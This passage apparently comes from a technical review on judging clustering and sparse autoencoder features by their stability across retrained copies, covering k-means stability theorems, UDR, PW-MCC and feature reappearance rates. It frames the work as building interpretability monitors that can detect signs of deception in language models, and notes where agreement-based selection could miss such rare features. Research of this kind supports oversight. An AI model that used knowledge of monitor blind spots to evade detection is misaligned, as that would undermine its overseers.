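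A small asymmetry in the data can make a clustering stable even when it has the wrong number of clusters. Ben-David and colleagues took points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With K = 3, k-means has to cut one interval in half. If each interval holds half the points, cutting either one gives a mean squared distance of 0.833, so the result is unstable. If the lower interval holds 49% of the points, cutting the upper one gives 0.823 and cutting the lower one 0.843. With enough data, every run then cuts the upper interval, so the result is stable even though K is wrong. Since real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, Ben-David and colleagues concluded that stability is not a suitable tool for choosing the number of clusters. Von Luxburg, a co-author, later called the theorem's interpretation "distressing", but also argued that much of the problem comes from assuming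 an ideal algorithm.

### How fast the instability disappears

Shamir and Tishby (2007) replied in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples* that the instability may approach zero at different speeds for different values of K. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size, so multiplying it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives a number that does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. If that number is smaller for one K than for another, a researcher can detect the difference with any amount of data.

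They proved this for three bell-shaped groups on a line, holding 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the points. With centres at −8, 0 and 8 and a standard deviation of 1, their large-sample bounds on the rescaled instability are at least about 0.019 for K = 2, at most 0.0004 for K = 3 and at least 0.4 for K = 4. The correct number, K = 3, is therefore at least 50 times as stable as either alternative. In simulations of the same design with up to about four million points, the rate of wrong choices did not rise with the sample size.

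Shamir and Tishby (2008), in *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering*, extended the analysis to k-means on almost any smooth distribution. In von Luxburg's simplified notation, the rescaled instability converges to

$$\sum_{i<j} \int_{B_{ij}} \frac{V_{ij}}{\lVert c_i - c_j \rVert}\, p(x)\, dx$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the boundary between clusters $i$ and $j$, $p(x)$ is the density of points along it, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the cluster centres, and $V_{ij}$ reflects how much the boundary moves from sample to sample. A boundary always shifts a little between samples. If it runs through a dense region, many points change sides, and if it runs through a gap, almost none do.

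This explains the result for the three unequal groups. K-means places the boundary between two clusters halfway between their centres. With K = 2, the groups at 0 and 8 share a centre at 4, so the boundary with the cluster at −8 is at −2, only two standard deviations from the middle group. With K = 3, the boundaries are at −4 and 4, four standard deviations from the nearest groups. With K = 4, one boundary cuts through the largest group.

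The same reasoning gives the wrong answer for the groups at 0, 4 and 20. With K = 2, the boundary is at 11, seven standard deviations from the nearest group. With K = 3, the boundary between the groups at 0 and 4 is only two standard deviations from each. K = 2 is therefore much more stable than the correct K = 3, with or without rescaling. Shamir and Tishby also found K = 2 the most stable choice in a simulation with three separate groups, one of them farther away than the others. They considered two a reasonable answer for such nested data, but noted that choosing K by stability may select the top level of a hierarchy when the user wants a lower one. Someone who needs to distinguish two similar kinds of deception, for example, would want the lower level.

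If K is too large, a boundary usually cuts through a real cluster and makes the result unstable, but if K is too small, every boundary can fall in a gap between clusters and the result can be stable. Von Luxburg therefore concluded that, for ideal k-means on well-separated clusters, instability tends to reveal a K that is too large but not one that is too small. The evenly spread points and the large cluster beside a small one are exceptions.

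### Real k-means

The k-means algorithm used in practice does not always find the best partition. It starts from K centres, often chosen at random. It then assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points, repeating these two steps until nothing changes. It can stop at a local optimum, a partition that these steps cannot improve even though a better one exists. Different starting centres can therefore lead to very different partitions of the same data.

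Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, showed that this flaw can help detect a K that is too large. If the clusters are far apart and each contains at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the clusters where they began. With two clusters and K = 3, one cluster starts with two centres and ends up split in two. If chance decides which cluster gets the extra centre, the final partition varies from run to run. With K = 2, each cluster gets one centre and the result is stable.

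Their proof covers two bell-shaped clusters in one dimension with unlimited data. It also requires wide gaps between the clusters and a good choice of starting centres, which they provide. In their worked cases, the cluster centres were 7 standard deviations apart for the stable result and 14.5 for the unstable one. Von Luxburg considers this work the strongest evidence for the stability of k-means, but expects it to apply only when the number of clusters is nearer 10 than 100. An SAE's decoder vectors could easily contain more families of concepts than that.

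The argument fails when K is too small, because the centres move between clusters. Von Luxburg illustrates this with three round clusters in a plane, centred at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). When they are equal in size and K = 2, k-means nearly always merges the upper two. When the cluster at (5, 7) holds 60% of the points and the others 20% each, it sometimes merges the upper two and sometimes the left two. K = 2 is wrong in both cases, but a stability check would detect the error only when the sizes are unequal.

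Real k-means also merges the groups at 0 and 4 in the example on the line. If it starts with centres at 0 and 4, the group at 20 joins the cluster centred at 4, and that centre moves to about 12. The group at 4 is now closer to the centre at 0, so it joins that cluster, and the assignments stop changing.

### Comparing with data that have no clusters

Raw instability tends to rise with K even when the data have no structure, because more clusters mean more boundaries for points to cross. Choosing the lowest value can therefore favour a small K for reasons that have nothing to do with the data. The usual correction is a kind of random control. The researcher repeats the whole procedure on structureless reference data and divides:

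$$\mathrm{Instab}_{norm}(K) = \frac{\mathrm{Instab}(K)}{\mathrm{Instab}_{null}(K)}$$

The reference data can be points spread evenly over the same region, or the real data with each coordinate shuffled separately, which keeps the values but breaks the relations between coordinates. A different version keeps the real clusterings and randomly permutes their labels among the points.

Suppose the instability is 0.05 for K = 2 and 0.08 for K = 6, while the reference data, which show the instability expected by chance, give 0.10 and 0.40. The raw values favour K = 2, but dividing them by the reference values gives 0.5 and 0.2, so K = 6 is the better choice.

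Normalisation corrects for the number of boundaries but not for their position. In the example with groups at 0, 4 and 20, the instability for K = 2 is so close to zero that dividing it by any ordinary reference value makes no practical difference. Von Luxburg wrote that normalisation often had no effect in her experience, though she had not studied this thoroughly. She added that nobody had convincingly compared the different versions of the method.

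### Looking for stable partitions inside the clusters

If stability can miss a K that is too small, one remedy is to look inside the clusters. Mourer, Forest and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, proposed that a good clustering should be stable and that none of its clusters should contain a stable partition of its own. Their criterion, Stadion, is a difference:

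$$\mathrm{Stadion}(K) = \mathrm{Stab}_{between}(K) - \mathrm{Stab}_{within}(K)$$

The between-cluster term is the ordinary stability of the whole partition. To get the within-cluster term, the researcher runs the clustering algorithm again inside each cluster, measures how stable the resulting pieces are, and averages the results, weighting each cluster by its size.

Suppose that stability runs from 0 to 1, that the partitions into two and three groups both score 1, and that splitting a single round group scores 0.2. For the groups at 0, 4 and 20, K = 2 merges the groups at 0 and 4 into one cluster, which holds two-thirds of the points and splits stably back into those groups. The within-cluster term is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0.2, or about 0.73, so Stadion is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. With K = 3, no cluster has a stable split, so Stadion is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the correct number of clusters has the higher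 score.

But the theorem also applies inside a cluster. A long cluster whose points are evenly spread has one best cut, through the middle. With enough data, that cut can be stable even though the two halves are not separate clusters, so Stadion could count the cluster as two.

*Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (2025) later used this criterion to compare five clustering methods, with K from 1 to 16. It chose hierarchical clustering, partly because some alternatives required too much computation. The paper did not test the criterion against known groups.

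Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, tested stability against known groups, though they didn't test Stadion. They used six kinds of synthetic data at three levels of difficulty. Each dataset had 1,500 points in five clusters, and they tried values of K from 3 to 7. The rule that performed well most consistently was to choose the largest K whose stability was within one standard error of the highest. This worked better than choosing the most stable K. The rule tends to select more clusters, which partly offsets stability's weakness when K is too small.

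On round clusters, most criteria for choosing the number of clusters, K, did almost as well as knowing the true number. On crescents and rings, the stability rule beat the silhouette and the other validity indices. But Wycik and colleagues had chosen an algorithm that suited each kind of data, such as spectral clustering for the rings. They also set the difficulty so that the chosen algorithm reached an adjusted Rand index of at least about 0.7 when given the true K. Their test therefore shows that stability can help to choose K when the algorithm already fits the data, which someone clustering activations cannot assume.

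On real data the results were mixed. For 5,000 bone-marrow cells that experts sorted into 14 types, the stability rule gave 10 clusters, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. The silhouette gave 7, and none of the validity indices led to an adjusted Rand index above 0.63. For mouse stem cells collected at four stages, stability did not clearly favor any number of clusters, but a second score selected four clusters. To compute this score, Wycik and colleagues trained a classifier on the cluster labels from one part of the data and checked whether its predictions matched a separate clustering of the rest. They recommend consulting it when the most stable solution looks too simple. But it would not reveal the merger on the line, because the same two groups would be merged in both parts of the data, and the classifier would predict that merger almost perfectly.

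### Variance and bias

Variance is the amount by which results differ from one run to the next. Bias is an error that the runs have in common. For clustering, the triangle inequality separates the two. If $T$ is the true partition and $C^*$ is the one that the algorithm approaches as the data grow, then

$$d(A(S), T) \leq d(A(S), C^*) + d(C^*, T)$$

The distance from $A(S)$ to $C^*$ varies with the sample, and repeated runs show how large it tends to be. The distance from $C^*$ to $T$ is the bias, which repeated runs of the same method can't reveal. With the groups at 0, 4 and 20 and K = 2, any two runs agree on almost every point, but each run misassigns a third of the points.

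More data can make this harder to notice. When instability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, quadrupling the number of points roughly halves it but does not change $C^*$. A biased method can therefore look increasingly reliable without getting closer to the truth. The same distinction between stability and correctness applies to SAE features that reappear across seeds, since every run minimises the same loss.

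High instability is still useful evidence. If two runs disagree on half the points, at least one run is wrong on at least a quarter of them, whatever the correct clustering is. But runs that agree can all be wrong in the same way. To find such a bias, a researcher has to change something the runs share, such as the algorithm or the distance measure, or compare the result with labels.

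## Ranking models by agreement between retrained copies

Repeated runs of a clustering method can agree on a wrong answer. The best evidence that agreement can still indicate the right one comes from research on disentanglement, which tries to recover the separate properties, or factors, that vary across a set of images, such as an object's size, colour and position. Researchers test these methods on artificial images, whose factors they know because they generated the images themselves. In the dSprites dataset, for example, each of the 737,280 images shows one figure, and the images differ in the figure's shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position.

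A model for this task turns each image into a short list of numbers, called latents. The representation is disentangled if each latent follows one factor, and entangled if the latents mix several.

### Two sets of factors behind the same images

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can recover the underlying factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the data and the model. For example, two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance can be rotated into a different pair with the same distribution, so the data alone can't identify the original pair.

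Suppose that size $z_1$ and position $z_2$ are independent and that each has a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2}{2}\right)$$

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Changing to axes at 45 degrees gives two new variables:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

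These are also independent and standard normal, but each one mixes size and position, so a representation that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other. A program that draws images from $z_1$ and $z_2$ could draw them from $u_1$ and $u_2$ instead, by first undoing the rotation. It would produce the same images with the same probabilities, so nobody could tell from the images alone which pair was the original.

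The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a joint density. If the factors are uniform instead of Gaussian, one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its hidden quantities, apart from harmless changes such as their order or sign. Disentanglement is not identifiable in general, even with unlimited data. But *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for any special structure in real data, which might lead some models to the true factors.

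### Good and bad runs of the same model

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven datasets, six settings per method and 50 seeds. They scored each model against the known factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the seed, so a researcher with a good method and setting would still have to pick out the good runs.

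Reconstruction error and three other common label-free scores showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings that had worked on one dataset were little help on another. When both the dataset and the measure of disentanglement changed, the transferred settings did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials, and they could not separate good seeds from bad ones. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the study, reached the same conclusion with over 14,000 models. It also found that labelled disentanglement metrics do not always agree with one another, which limits how well any label-free score can agree with them.

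### Why some models find the factors anyway

All six methods were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder computes a mean and a variance for each latent. During training, the VAE adds random noise with that variance to the mean, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the noisy latents. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that keeps the latents close to a standard normal distribution. This penalty increases when the noise is low. In the β-VAE, β sets the weight of the penalty.

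The VAE adds noise to each latent separately, which breaks the symmetry between rotated solutions. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) showed that this makes VAEs behave locally like principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most.

For example, suppose that a unit change in position alters an image by 3, a unit change in size alters it by 1 in a perpendicular direction, and the penalty fixes the product of the two noise variances at 0.01. If each latent holds one factor, the best variances are 1/30 for position and 0.3 for size, and the noise adds an error of 9/30 + 0.3 = 0.6. If each latent is an equal mixture of the two factors, a unit change in either latent alters the image by √5. The best variances are then 0.1 each, and the error is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the loss is lower when the factors are separate. If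 both factors altered the image by the same amount, rotating the latents would not change the loss.

### Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, used this result to choose models without labels. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), rests on two assumptions:

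- Disentangled VAEs trained on the same data have the same latents, apart from their order and sign.
- Entangled VAEs differ from one another.

The theory of VAEs supports the first assumption. Support for the second is mostly empirical and comes from studies in which networks trained on the same task ended up with different internal representations.

To calculate UDR, a researcher

1. trains copies of a model with the same settings and different seeds,
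2. gives two copies the same images and measures the similarity $R_{ab}$ between every latent $a$ of one copy and every latent $b$ of the other, ignoring signs,
3. scores how close the latents come to a one-to-one match, and
4. repeats this with other copies and takes the median as the model's score.

In step 3, each latent $a$ gets the score

$$q_a = \frac{\max_b R_{ab}^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}$$

The other copy's latents are scored the same way, and the result for the pair is the average over both copies, excluding latents that carry almost no information.

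Suppose each copy has two latents. If the second copy holds the same factors in the opposite order, with one sign reversed, each latent has similarities of 1 and 0, and the score is 1. If the second copy's latents are rotated by 45 degrees, every similarity is about 0.71 and the score falls to 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. But if both copies have the same 45-degree rotation, the score is 1 again. UDR therefore can't detect an entangled representation that every copy shares.

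### How well the ranking matched the labels

Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, covering six kinds of VAE, six settings of each, 50 seeds and three datasets. They could compare UDR with labelled metrics for the 3,600 models trained on dSprites and on 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of a coloured object in a room.

The average Spearman correlation between UDR and four labelled metrics was 0.54. Comparing copies across settings as well as within them raised it to 0.60. The labelled metrics correlated with each other slightly more strongly, at 0.67 on average. These averages come from three of the six kinds of VAE and a fifth of the trained models, and the individual correlations varied widely. For one kind of VAE, UDR's correlation with the mutual information gap (MIG), a metric that is higher when a model stores each factor in a single latent, was 0.40 on one dataset and 0.81 on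 the other.

The method did not need many copies. On dSprites, UDR's correlation with one labelled metric was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45. UDR also predicted how useful the representations would be. Its correlation with the fairness of classifiers built on them was 0.80, compared with an average of 0.72 for the labelled metrics. In a separate test, its correlation with how quickly an agent learned to sort objects by colour was 0.56.

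UDR disagreed most with DCI Disentanglement, a labelled metric, on β-VAEs trained on dSprites. Duan and colleagues looked at how the images changed as they varied each latent, and concluded that UDR was right and the metric was wrong. Their visual check is weak evidence because they designed UDR, but labelled metrics are known to reward only one way of dividing up the factors. Colour, for instance, can be divided into hue and saturation or into amounts of red, green and blue. UDR can give a high score to whichever division the retrained copies share. This flexibility may not suit someone building a monitor, since the shared division may not include the concept they need to monitor.

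### Agreement on only the easy factors

UDR scores a model by how closely it resembles the other copies, so a single good model among bad ones gets a low score. UDR also doesn't penalise a model for missing factors. Duan and colleagues found that models with only some of the factors often scored higher than models with all of them.

Models can agree while missing the same factors, which became a serious problem when Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) used UDR to guide training in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*. They trained a population of models and repeatedly replaced the low-scoring ones with altered versions of the high-scoring ones. The models came to agree closely, but only on the factors that changed the images most. In one example, UDR was 0.899, while MIG was 0.198 and DCI Disentanglement was 0.210, both with a maximum of 1. On dSprites, the first round of training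 found horizontal and vertical position and missed shape, size and rotation.

To fix this, Estermann and colleagues restricted the data to images in which the factors already found hardly varied, and trained again. In later rounds, the models learned size, rotation and shape. The researchers then used the latents from each round as substitute labels for a final model, which scored better on average than earlier unsupervised methods on both datasets. On dSprites, however, the final model in their example still encoded only size and the two positions, as did a model trained with the true labels.

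Picking SAE features by agreement could have the same problem. The features that every run finds may be those that explain the most variation in the activations, and these are unlikely to include a rare sign of deception.

### Matching the decoder vectors of two SAEs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a similar score for SAEs, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). An SAE's dictionary is its full set of decoder vectors. The score pairs each decoder vector $a_i$ in one SAE with a different vector $b_j$ in the other, so as to make the average similarity as high as possible:

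$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

Here $M$ runs over all one-to-one pairings, $n$ is the number of features in each SAE, and each term is the absolute cosine similarity of a pair.

Suppose one SAE has the decoder vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a retrained copy has (0, −1, 0), (0.96, 0, 0.28) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The copy's first vector matches (0, 1, 0) perfectly. Its other two vectors are both closest to (1, 0, 0), but only one of them can be paired with it. The best matching pairs (0.96, 0, 0.28) with (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) with (0, 0, 1). The absolute cosines are 1, 0.96 and 0.6, so PW-MCC is 2.56/3, or about 0.85, which is fairly high even though the vectors in the last pair are 53 degrees apart.

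### When sparse features are identifiable

For clustering, Ben-David and colleagues proved that a single best solution makes runs agree, whether or not it is correct. An identifiability theorem can supply the missing part, by giving conditions under which the single solution is the true one. Song and colleagues adapted such a theorem from earlier work on sparse codes. It requires that

- every activation is a combination of at most $k$ true directions,
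- the SAE rebuilds the activations exactly, with at most $k$ active features each,
- no two different codes with at most $k$ active features produce the same activation, and
- the data include enough different combinations.

Two dictionaries of the same size that meet these conditions must be identical, except for the order, sign and length of their vectors. Sparsity therefore distinguishes an SAE's features from rotated versions of them, as separate noise does for a VAE, because the rotated versions would usually need more than $k$ features active at once.

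The third condition can easily fail, as in the earlier example where the activation (3, 4) had two different codes. The fourth can require an enormous amount of data. For $m$ features with $k$ active, the guarantee uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ activations. That is 940,800 for 16 features with three active, and about $3.6\times10^{16}$ for 16,384 features with only two active. Less data may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

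An earlier version of the paper, *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), argued that training a TopK SAE directly optimises for the theorem's conditions. The 2026 version treats a high PW-MCC on a language model only as evidence that the features are approximately consistent, not as proof that they are identifiable.

### Testing agreement against planted features

To test whether PW-MCC reflects how well SAEs recover the true directions in the data, Song and colleagues generated 50,000 artificial eight-dimensional activations, each combining three of 16 random directions. They trained SAEs with 16 features, using five seeds. They then compared PW-MCC with a truth score, calculated the same way but with the original 16 directions in place of the second SAE.

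The truth score was 0.97 for TopK SAEs, which had the correct number of active features, and 0.63 for standard SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty instead. PW-MCC rose and fell with the truth score during training and ended close to it for both types of SAE. For the standard SAEs, the truth score peaked at 0.72 and then declined, so PW-MCC could have helped a researcher decide when to stop training.

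The result for the standard SAEs is less impressive than it looks, because with only eight dimensions, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would score about 0.6 by a rough calculation. The test therefore shows that agreement can separate nearly perfect recovery from something close to chance, but it gives less evidence about how well agreement ranks the cases in between.

### Agreement on a language model's activations

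Song and colleagues next trained seven kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 features, on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. Random directions in the model's 768-dimensional space would score only about 0.14, so chance can't explain the result. But Song and colleagues had chosen the settings that gave each kind of SAE its highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is close to the best case. It is also an average, and frequent features matched much better than rare ones.

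BatchTopK SAEs were among the most consistent across retrained copies on Pythia-160M, but SAEs of the same design found almost none of the true directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Although the two tests differed in many ways, the contrast is a reason not to treat agreement on a real model as a measure of how well an SAE recovers true directions.

Song and colleagues also checked whether matching features had similar meanings. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and the similarity of the two explanations in each pair was then rated from 1 to 10. In samples of 20 pairs from each range, the average rating was 1.71 for pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.11 and 8.28 for those above 0.58. About 83% of all pairs were in the top range. So a researcher would usually draw similar conclusions from the explanations of two features with similar decoder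 vectors in different SAEs. But Song and colleagues warn that consistent features can still have plausible but unfaithful explanations.

### Conditions for trusting agreement

PW-MCC tracked the truth score most closely when the SAE had the same number of features as the data. With 160 features for 80 true directions, the truth score was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77. Each run found good matches for the true directions, but its 80 spare features could differ between runs, and these counted towards PW-MCC but not the truth score. With 80 features for 800 true directions, the truth score was 0.75 and PW-MCC was 0.60. Low agreement can therefore mean that an SAE is too large or too small, and nobody knows the right SAE size for a language model.

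Song and colleagues found that, in artificial data, both PW-MCC and the truth score fell when a TopK SAE had too many or too few active features. Choosing the number with the highest agreement was therefore a sensible way to set the sparsity in that data. Reconstruction error can't be used to detect too many active features, because it always falls when the SAE can use more.

The model class must also favour the true solution. Duan and colleagues recommend testing UDR on simple datasets with known factors before using it with a new kind of model. Even for VAEs, the result depends on the images. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) made small changes to the images in 3D Shapes that kept all the factors intact but made an entangled representation easier to decode. The average MIG of β-VAEs fell from 0.60 to 0.09. Random noise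 of the same maximum size did not lower it (0.66). A method not based on VAEs did about as well on the altered images as on the originals.

Zietlow and colleagues did not measure agreement between the copies, but they designed the changes to favour a particular entangled representation. If most copies had converged on it, UDR would have given those copies high scores. Copies can also agree for reasons unrelated to the data, such as a shared starting point.

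Correlations between factors can have a similar effect without anyone altering the data. In photographs of people, for example, foot length and height tend to increase together. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved that if the true factors are correlated, a VAE that assumes independent latents can match the data perfectly only with an entangled representation. They then trained 180 models on a version of 3D Shapes in which object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated. Even in the model with the best DCI Disentanglement score, one latent tracked the joint increase in size and angle, and another tracked the smaller departures from it. Retrained copies could agree on both latents even though neither measures size or angle alone.

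## Keeping sparse autoencoder features that reappear across seeds

UDR and PW-MCC score a whole model, but someone building a monitor needs a score for each feature. One obvious test is whether a feature reappears when a researcher retrains the SAE with a new seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in the other.

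Paulo and Belrose used a strict definition of a counterpart. Every SAE feature has an encoder vector as well as a decoder vector, and the encoder vector determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

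On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features per SAE, 42% of the features were shared. The unmatched share fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, although its closest match in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

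### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues turned this comparison into a score for each feature. They trained $N+1$ SAEs on the same data and picked one as the anchor. For each anchor feature $i$, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right]$$

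Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder vector of the anchor feature and $d_j^{(k)}$ is that of feature $j$ in run $k$. The result estimates the probability that the anchor feature will reappear in a new run.

The main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. A feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs (91 or more of 95) and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% (four or fewer). About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The average reappearance probability was 0.75.

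Gerasimov and colleagues switched off stable and unstable features separately and measured the damage to the reconstruction. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one. Explained variance still fell only slightly, and it fell much more when they switched off the stable features. GPT-2's predictions showed the same pattern when the damaged reconstruction replaced the real activations. Stability therefore picks out the features that contribute most to reconstruction. This is useful to know but roughly what one would expect, since every run is trained to reconstruct activations.

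The researchers found stronger evidence for stability as a criterion when they trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. A large stable share therefore depends on something the language model has learned. Explanation scores could be high for both the trained and the random network, so stability was the better criterion in this control.

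Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off near 8% after ten billion tokens. The shares also varied widely between models. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features per SAE, 68% were stable and 0.5% unstable. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, with 65,536 features, 32% were stable and 47% unstable.

### The dispute over TopK

Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs agreed less across seeds than SAEs trained with the standard L1 penalty on total feature activity, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had the highest PW-MCC. They argued that TopK helps because it fixes the number of active features, as their identifiability theorem requires. They also observed that their L1-trained SAEs had more features that were hardly ever active, which matched poorly and lowered the average.

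The two teams also used different metrics. Song and colleagues tuned each design for PW-MCC, which averages the cosines of all pairs, whereas Paulo and Belrose counted the pairs above a threshold. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, PW-MCC would be 0.69, but the portion of pairs above the threshold would be zero.

The GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues support Paulo and Belrose:

| SAE design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
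|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |

L1-trained SAEs were more stable both at a similar number of active features and at a similar explained variance (the second and third rows). One possible reason for the conflict with Song and colleagues is that Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term that revives inactive features. This may have kept their L1-trained SAEs from developing the large number of rarely active features, though neither team tested that.

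This makes it awkward to choose between designs by stability. On GPT-2, we would pick the L1-trained SAE, but TopK recovered the true directions far better in Song and colleagues' artificial data.

### How many seeds are enough

Few people can train 96 SAEs for every layer they want to monitor, so a common shortcut is to train two or three and keep the features that appear in all of them. If the runs are independent, a feature that reappears in each new seed with probability $p$ passes a check against $n$ other seeds with probability $p^n$. A feature that reappears only half the time therefore passes a check against two other seeds 25% of the time.

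| Reappearance probability | Passes 2 other seeds | Passes 5 | Passes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 77% | 60% |

Requiring a match in every run removes more of the doubtful features as seeds are added, but it also removes more good ones. With ten other seeds, it removes 40% of the features that reappear 95% of the time. Recording the proportion of matches, $\hat{p}_i$, avoids this, although the estimate is imprecise when $n$ is small. For a feature with $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.35 with two comparisons and 0.05 with 95.

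### Why a real feature can be unstable

A feature may fail to reappear because it was an accident of one run, but Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that there can be another reason. They created 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 spread throughout the space and 20 lying in a single plane. They summed eight of these directions to make each artificial activation, then trained TopK SAEs on the activations with several seeds.

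The SAE features for the 80 spread-out directions reappeared almost every time and matched the true directions closely. Features for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched less closely, even though these directions were just as real.

Any point between two directions in a plane is a sum of positive amounts of those two, so many different sets of learned directions reconstruct the activations about equally well. Which set the SAE learns depends on the seed. The plane itself is much easier to recover, and the subspaces that different runs learned for these 20 directions were clearly more similar to each other than random subspaces would be.

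The low rate also suggests that the learned features bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane. If an SAE had four features evenly spaced in the plane, any direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of one of them, which is just close enough for a cosine of 0.7 and therefore a match.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The decoder vectors of unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than those of equally large sets of stable features (an effective 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, against about 80%), and the main directions of the unstable set in one run also described the unstable set in another. But even the low end of that range is about 450 dimensions, so a monitor that watched the whole subspace would detect many concepts at once. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their model demonstrates one mechanism and doesn't prove that every unstable feature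 arises this way.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to be stable. They had expected the opposite, as the account above would suggest, because crowding gives the SAE more freedom to choose between similar directions. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. A randomly chosen stable feature is more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one with probability 0.816. The corresponding figure is 0.610 for activation frequency, the baseline, and 0.869 for a classifier that combines six such statistics from a single run.

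Crowding could have produced this result trivially if any direction in a dense region were likely to have some match. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared the activations of matched features on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and no more than 0.03 for the second best, so the match was usually the same feature rather than a neighbour. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that every run must cover. The subspace mechanism may still explain some unstable features, but crowding in the dictionary is evidently a poor sign of it.

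The classifier could make retraining unnecessary. One fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, almost as high as one fitted on Pythia-160M itself (0.852). On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after the researchers rescaled its inputs for the new model, but 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. Its labels came from only two comparisons per feature and have the error rates worked out above, though a run with five seeds gave slightly better predictions.

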